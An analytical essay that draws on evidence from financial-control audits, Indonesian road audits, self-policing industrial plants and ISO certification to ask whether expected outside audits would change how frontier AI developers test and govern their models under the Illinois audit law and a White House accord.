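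Spending more time on audits doesn't necessarily make them better. One audit committee member told GAO that the hours auditors spent testing controls at one company rose from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and that the company's audit fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. Companies complained that the PCAOB pursued lower-level issues and wanted more documentation. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had been the same since 2007. Auditors still missed serious problems. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that later had to correct their accounts, which found that auditors had warned of bad controls at 34% of them during the misstated period or the year before, and had approved the controls at the rest.

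The United States may soon have far fewer of these audits. In May 2026 the SEC proposed raising the threshold, and Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* reports the SEC's estimate that 26.7% of listed companies would be newly exempt. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected that about 81% of domestic companies would then have no audit of their controls by default. If the SEC adopts the proposal, researchers will be able to study the effects of a much larger change than the one in 2020.

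### An audit announced in advance

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken reported an experiment that assigned audits at random, which none of the Sarbanes-Oxley studies did. It covered more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Some villages learned before construction began that government auditors would examine their project, while the others faced the usual chance of about 4%. Afterwards, engineers dug into the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour had cost, and compared this with what each village had claimed to spend.

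Making an audit certain cut the share of money that went missing by eight percentage points. Villagers knew about the audit before they built anything, so this result comes much closer to testing the effect of expecting an audit than a comparison of listed companies does. A good deal of money still went missing. The audited projects also hired more relatives of village leaders, which suggests that some leaders found a way to benefit that auditors could less easily fault.

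Like the Gujarat experiment, this one depended on measurements that outsiders could make for themselves, which are harder to come by in AI.

### Promises to police oneself

Illinois will mostly hold developers to promises they have written themselves. Industrial plants have made similar promises under American environmental law. An EPA policy reduces fines for firms that find and report their own violations, and a plant that uses it effectively commits to keep checking itself. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) used records from 1993 to 2003 of plants covered by the Clean Air Act to examine which ones then complied better with the law.

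Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment, and significantly less likely if they had poor records. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement. Ruvinsky, who wrote about the study for the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, attributes the effect to regulators' "watchful eyes more than their shaking fists". Short told her that activists can do some of the watching too.

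Toffel and Short's companion study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that plants that committed to police themselves went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. They found strong evidence of this at plants with clean records and none at plants with worse records. Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of the plants that had volunteered. Inspectors who visit less often will find fewer violations, so a count of violations is hard to interpret, which is a good reason to measure releases instead.

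The plants chose whether to make the promise, so some of the difference may come from managers who had already decided to improve. Even so, the two studies are consistent. The promise helped at plants that were already fairly well run and were being monitored, and there is little sign that it reformed badly run ones. For AI, this is an argument against relaxing oversight of a developer just because it has signed a pledge. The White House accord has no penalty for breaking it. Short and Toffel's evidence suggests that a pledge can work without one, but the accord also gives no government agency the job of monitoring developers.

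### Management certificates

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, is related to two much older standards, ISO 9001 for quality management and ISO 14001 for environmental management. Both are used to certify that an organisation has procedures and follows them, but neither sets requirements for the product itself or limits on pollution. Researchers have had decades to study whether certified firms change their practices or only their documentation.

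The best-known favourable result comes from Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), which examined about 3,700 American industrial facilities. They tried to correct statistically for facilities choosing whether to join ISO 14001, and found that joining improved compliance with government environmental rules. The standard doesn't set emission limits, so the effect went beyond paperwork. They suggested that the certificate's reputation gave firms a reason to do expensive work they wouldn't have done on their own.

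In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel compared Californian companies that adopted the ISO 9001 quality management standard with matched companies that didn't, nearly 1,000 in all. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching can account for a company's size, industry and earlier growth, but not for other improvements that a new manager might have made while introducing the standard.

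Interviews inside certified organisations are less encouraging. Olivier Boiral studied nine of them in Canada for *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007) and found that many had adopted the standard largely for show. Staff produced the documents auditors wanted to see, while daily work went on much as before. Nine cases are too few to show how common this is, but they show that a facility can pass the audits without changing much, which a statistical average would hide.

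*Firm Self-regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (2006), a survey of certified firms in China by Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor, offers an explanation for the difference. Firms implemented ISO 9000, the family of standards that includes ISO 9001, more thoroughly when their customers cared about it, monitored them and might punish them for failing. Where a customer only wanted to see a certificate, firms could safely do the minimum. The survey relies on firms' own reports, but the pattern is the same as in Short and Toffel's plants.

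Newer work hasn't settled the question. Boiral and colleagues reviewed 94 studies in *Adoption and Outcomes of ISO 14001* (2018) and found that most were optimistic about the standard's benefits. But many studies in this field ask managers whether the certificate helped, and managers who spent a year obtaining it have a reason to say it did.

A bank that buys a chatbot should ask the supplier for its test logs as well as its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Suppliers will have a reason to follow their procedures in practice if enough customers ask for the logs. There is little reason to expect better results than Boiral found if customers accept the certificate alone.

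### Which of these conditions exist in AI

| Case | What AI development has in common with it | What is different in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of financial controls | The company assesses its own controls and an outsider checks the assessment, as Illinois will require | Accountants have settled standards, a regulator inspects their work, and corrected accounts eventually expose some errors |
| Indonesian roads | From 2028, large developers will know a year ahead that an audit is coming | Engineers could measure what was missing |
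| Self-policing plants | The company finds its own violations and writes its own promises | American regulators already inspected the plants and could fine them for pollution itself |
| ISO 9001 and 14001 | ISO/IEC 42001 certifies procedures in the same way | Researchers can count violations and injuries; a developer's systems change much faster than most factories |

In each of the older cases, such as accounting, someone outside the firm could eventually find out whether it had done its work properly. In AI, much of that knowledge stays with the developer. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says frontier companies largely control what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public. A regulator that wanted the effects seen in accounting would have to change that first. A legal duty alone may achieve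 little, as New York's hiring law shows.

### Do developers act on what outsiders find?

The prospect of an audit can influence a developer only if a bad finding has consequences. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked for such consequences in public records. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

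Most of these findings didn't call for a response. The researchers classified 211 as adverse, meaning they were based on evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might be a credible safety hazard under frontier developers' own safety frameworks. This test is fair because it judges companies by risks they have said they care about. Of the adverse findings, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

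They found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of those 179, or 86%. A response counted only if the company documented a particular remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and said explicitly that it was responding to the finding. A general statement about taking safety seriously wouldn't count, nor would a fix that the company made quietly or announced without mentioning the evaluator.

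The 86% may therefore include problems that developers fixed privately. A developer may keep quiet about a repair because the details would help people attack older versions, or because its lawyers don't want a public list of admitted faults. It may have already known about the flaw and see no reason to credit anyone, or it may have replaced the model by the time the report comes out. The public record is consistent with companies having privately fixed none of the 154 silent cases, which would mean they dealt with 14% of the 179, or half of them, which would bring the total to 102, or 57%.

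The sample may also leave out the findings that developers are most likely to act on. The 1,120 exclude any flaw that a government tester reports to the company but that never appears in a published report. Some of the worst findings could be missing too, because evaluators depend on developers for access and may soften or drop a finding before publication.

The study shows that outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer responded. This weakens developers' incentive to fix flaws, even if they fix more than they announce, because customers can't reward the companies that do. Governments reacted somewhat more visibly than companies did. The Belfer Center team found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

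Casper and his colleagues also compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. Response and follow-up would probably do the most to give developers a reason to fear an audit, but the Illinois law doesn't require a developer to respond to its auditor's recommendations.

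### What developers promise to check

Safety frameworks are another way to see whether companies are building the controls that an auditor would test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores, so readers can challenge individual judgements.

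Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. A more realistic benchmark is the best score any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion. A company that matched all of those would have scored 54%, three times the median.

The gap was widest in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. A company combining the best practices would have scored 75%, but the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero. Only Anthropic described a similar role in detail, and it scored 75% on that measure.

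Unlike a test for dangerous biology, an internal audit doesn't depend on new science. Large companies such as Microsoft already have internal auditors for their finances. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance scores could rise faster than other scores because companies can copy what other industries do. A company that expected an outside audit could set up an internal audit team within months, so internal audit is a good place to look for the effect of outside audits.

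However, Stelling and colleagues note that they scored whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was, and that a company's practice may differ from its framework. One of the seven companies that scored zero might have had capable internal auditors its framework didn't mention.

They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. GovAI similarly notes that many developers say they use outside evaluations "where appropriate". Such wording makes it hard for an auditor to tell when a company has broken a commitment.

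The retreat seems to have continued. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July that, according to an outside review, the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The Future of Life Institute published broader ratings the same month, with separate grades for safety frameworks and governance. It also surveyed companies about outside testing before release and about the models they use internally. The survey could capture practices that a framework leaves out. The institute's grades and SaferAI's percentages measure different things, so comparing them can't show a trend.

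Companies may have weakened their commitments because nobody was checking and competition was getting tougher, or because they expected somebody to check soon. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives their lawyers a reason to want fewer firm promises in those documents. Economic reasoning predicts that companies would narrow their claims in this second case. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing whether companies also changed their actual tests, but outsiders can't see whether a developer that deleted a promise still keeps it.

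### Signs of preparation since mid-2026

The White House accord has produced the most explicit commitments so far. They include the December promise to form internal safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. Stan reports that the deadlines resulted from a meeting between the companies and the government's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

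If the companies set up the teams on time, they will have kept a promise to the president. That would be welcome, but it wouldn't show that they feared what an auditor might find, because the same accord calls for both the internal team and the auditor. A better sign would be a step they hadn't promised, such as rerunning old tests whose records were incomplete or giving safety staff the power to stop a release. Illinois offers a clearer test because its law doesn't tell developers to set up an internal audit team. If a developer set one up before 2028 and gave the coming audit as its reason, that would be good evidence that the audit prompted the change.

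Companies have also given outsiders more access. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with evaluators, amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make such access produce useful results.

Evaluators now have wider access, but this is little evidence that the developers' own testing has improved. The access may also have causes other than the law in Illinois. A serious incident such as the breach at Hugging Face gives a company plenty of reasons to invite evaluators in, including worried customers, whether or not such a law exists. The companies may also have hoped that voluntary access would make stricter laws seem unnecessary.

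OpenAI has tried to influence how outsiders will test its models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (29 May 2026) sets out lessons on designing valid evaluations, which OpenAI hopes will inform emerging standards. The advice may well be sound, since few people have more experience testing these models. But OpenAI will also benefit if auditors adopt methods it already uses. It published the playbook before the governor of Illinois signed the audit law and before the accord existed, so neither can fully explain why it did so.

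The clearest improvements in a developer's internal work came after outsiders had reviewed it. For example, Anthropic revised its risk reports in response to METR's questions. Fewer such problems in the next report, before METR had read it, would suggest that Anthropic had improved its work in anticipation of review. The record is discouraging, because only months after its first review, METR found the survey evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 report inadequate.

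Outsiders would not see much of a company's preparation for audits. A company doesn't normally announce that it has started to keep better test logs, and it has legal reasons not to admit that the old ones were poor. Hiring is more visible, but it is easy to misinterpret. Anthropic's stock market listing will bring it under Sarbanes-Oxley, so if it advertises for internal auditors, it may be hiring them to check its accounts.

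Researchers could use SaferAI's scores as a baseline and score developers again after the Illinois audits begin, comparing those that the law covers with those below its thresholds. They would have so few companies to compare that even a large difference could be due to chance. For example, four of six covered developers might add an internal audit team, compared with one of six others. If the law made no difference and five of the twelve happened to add a team, a split at least that favourable to the law would still occur about 12% of the time.
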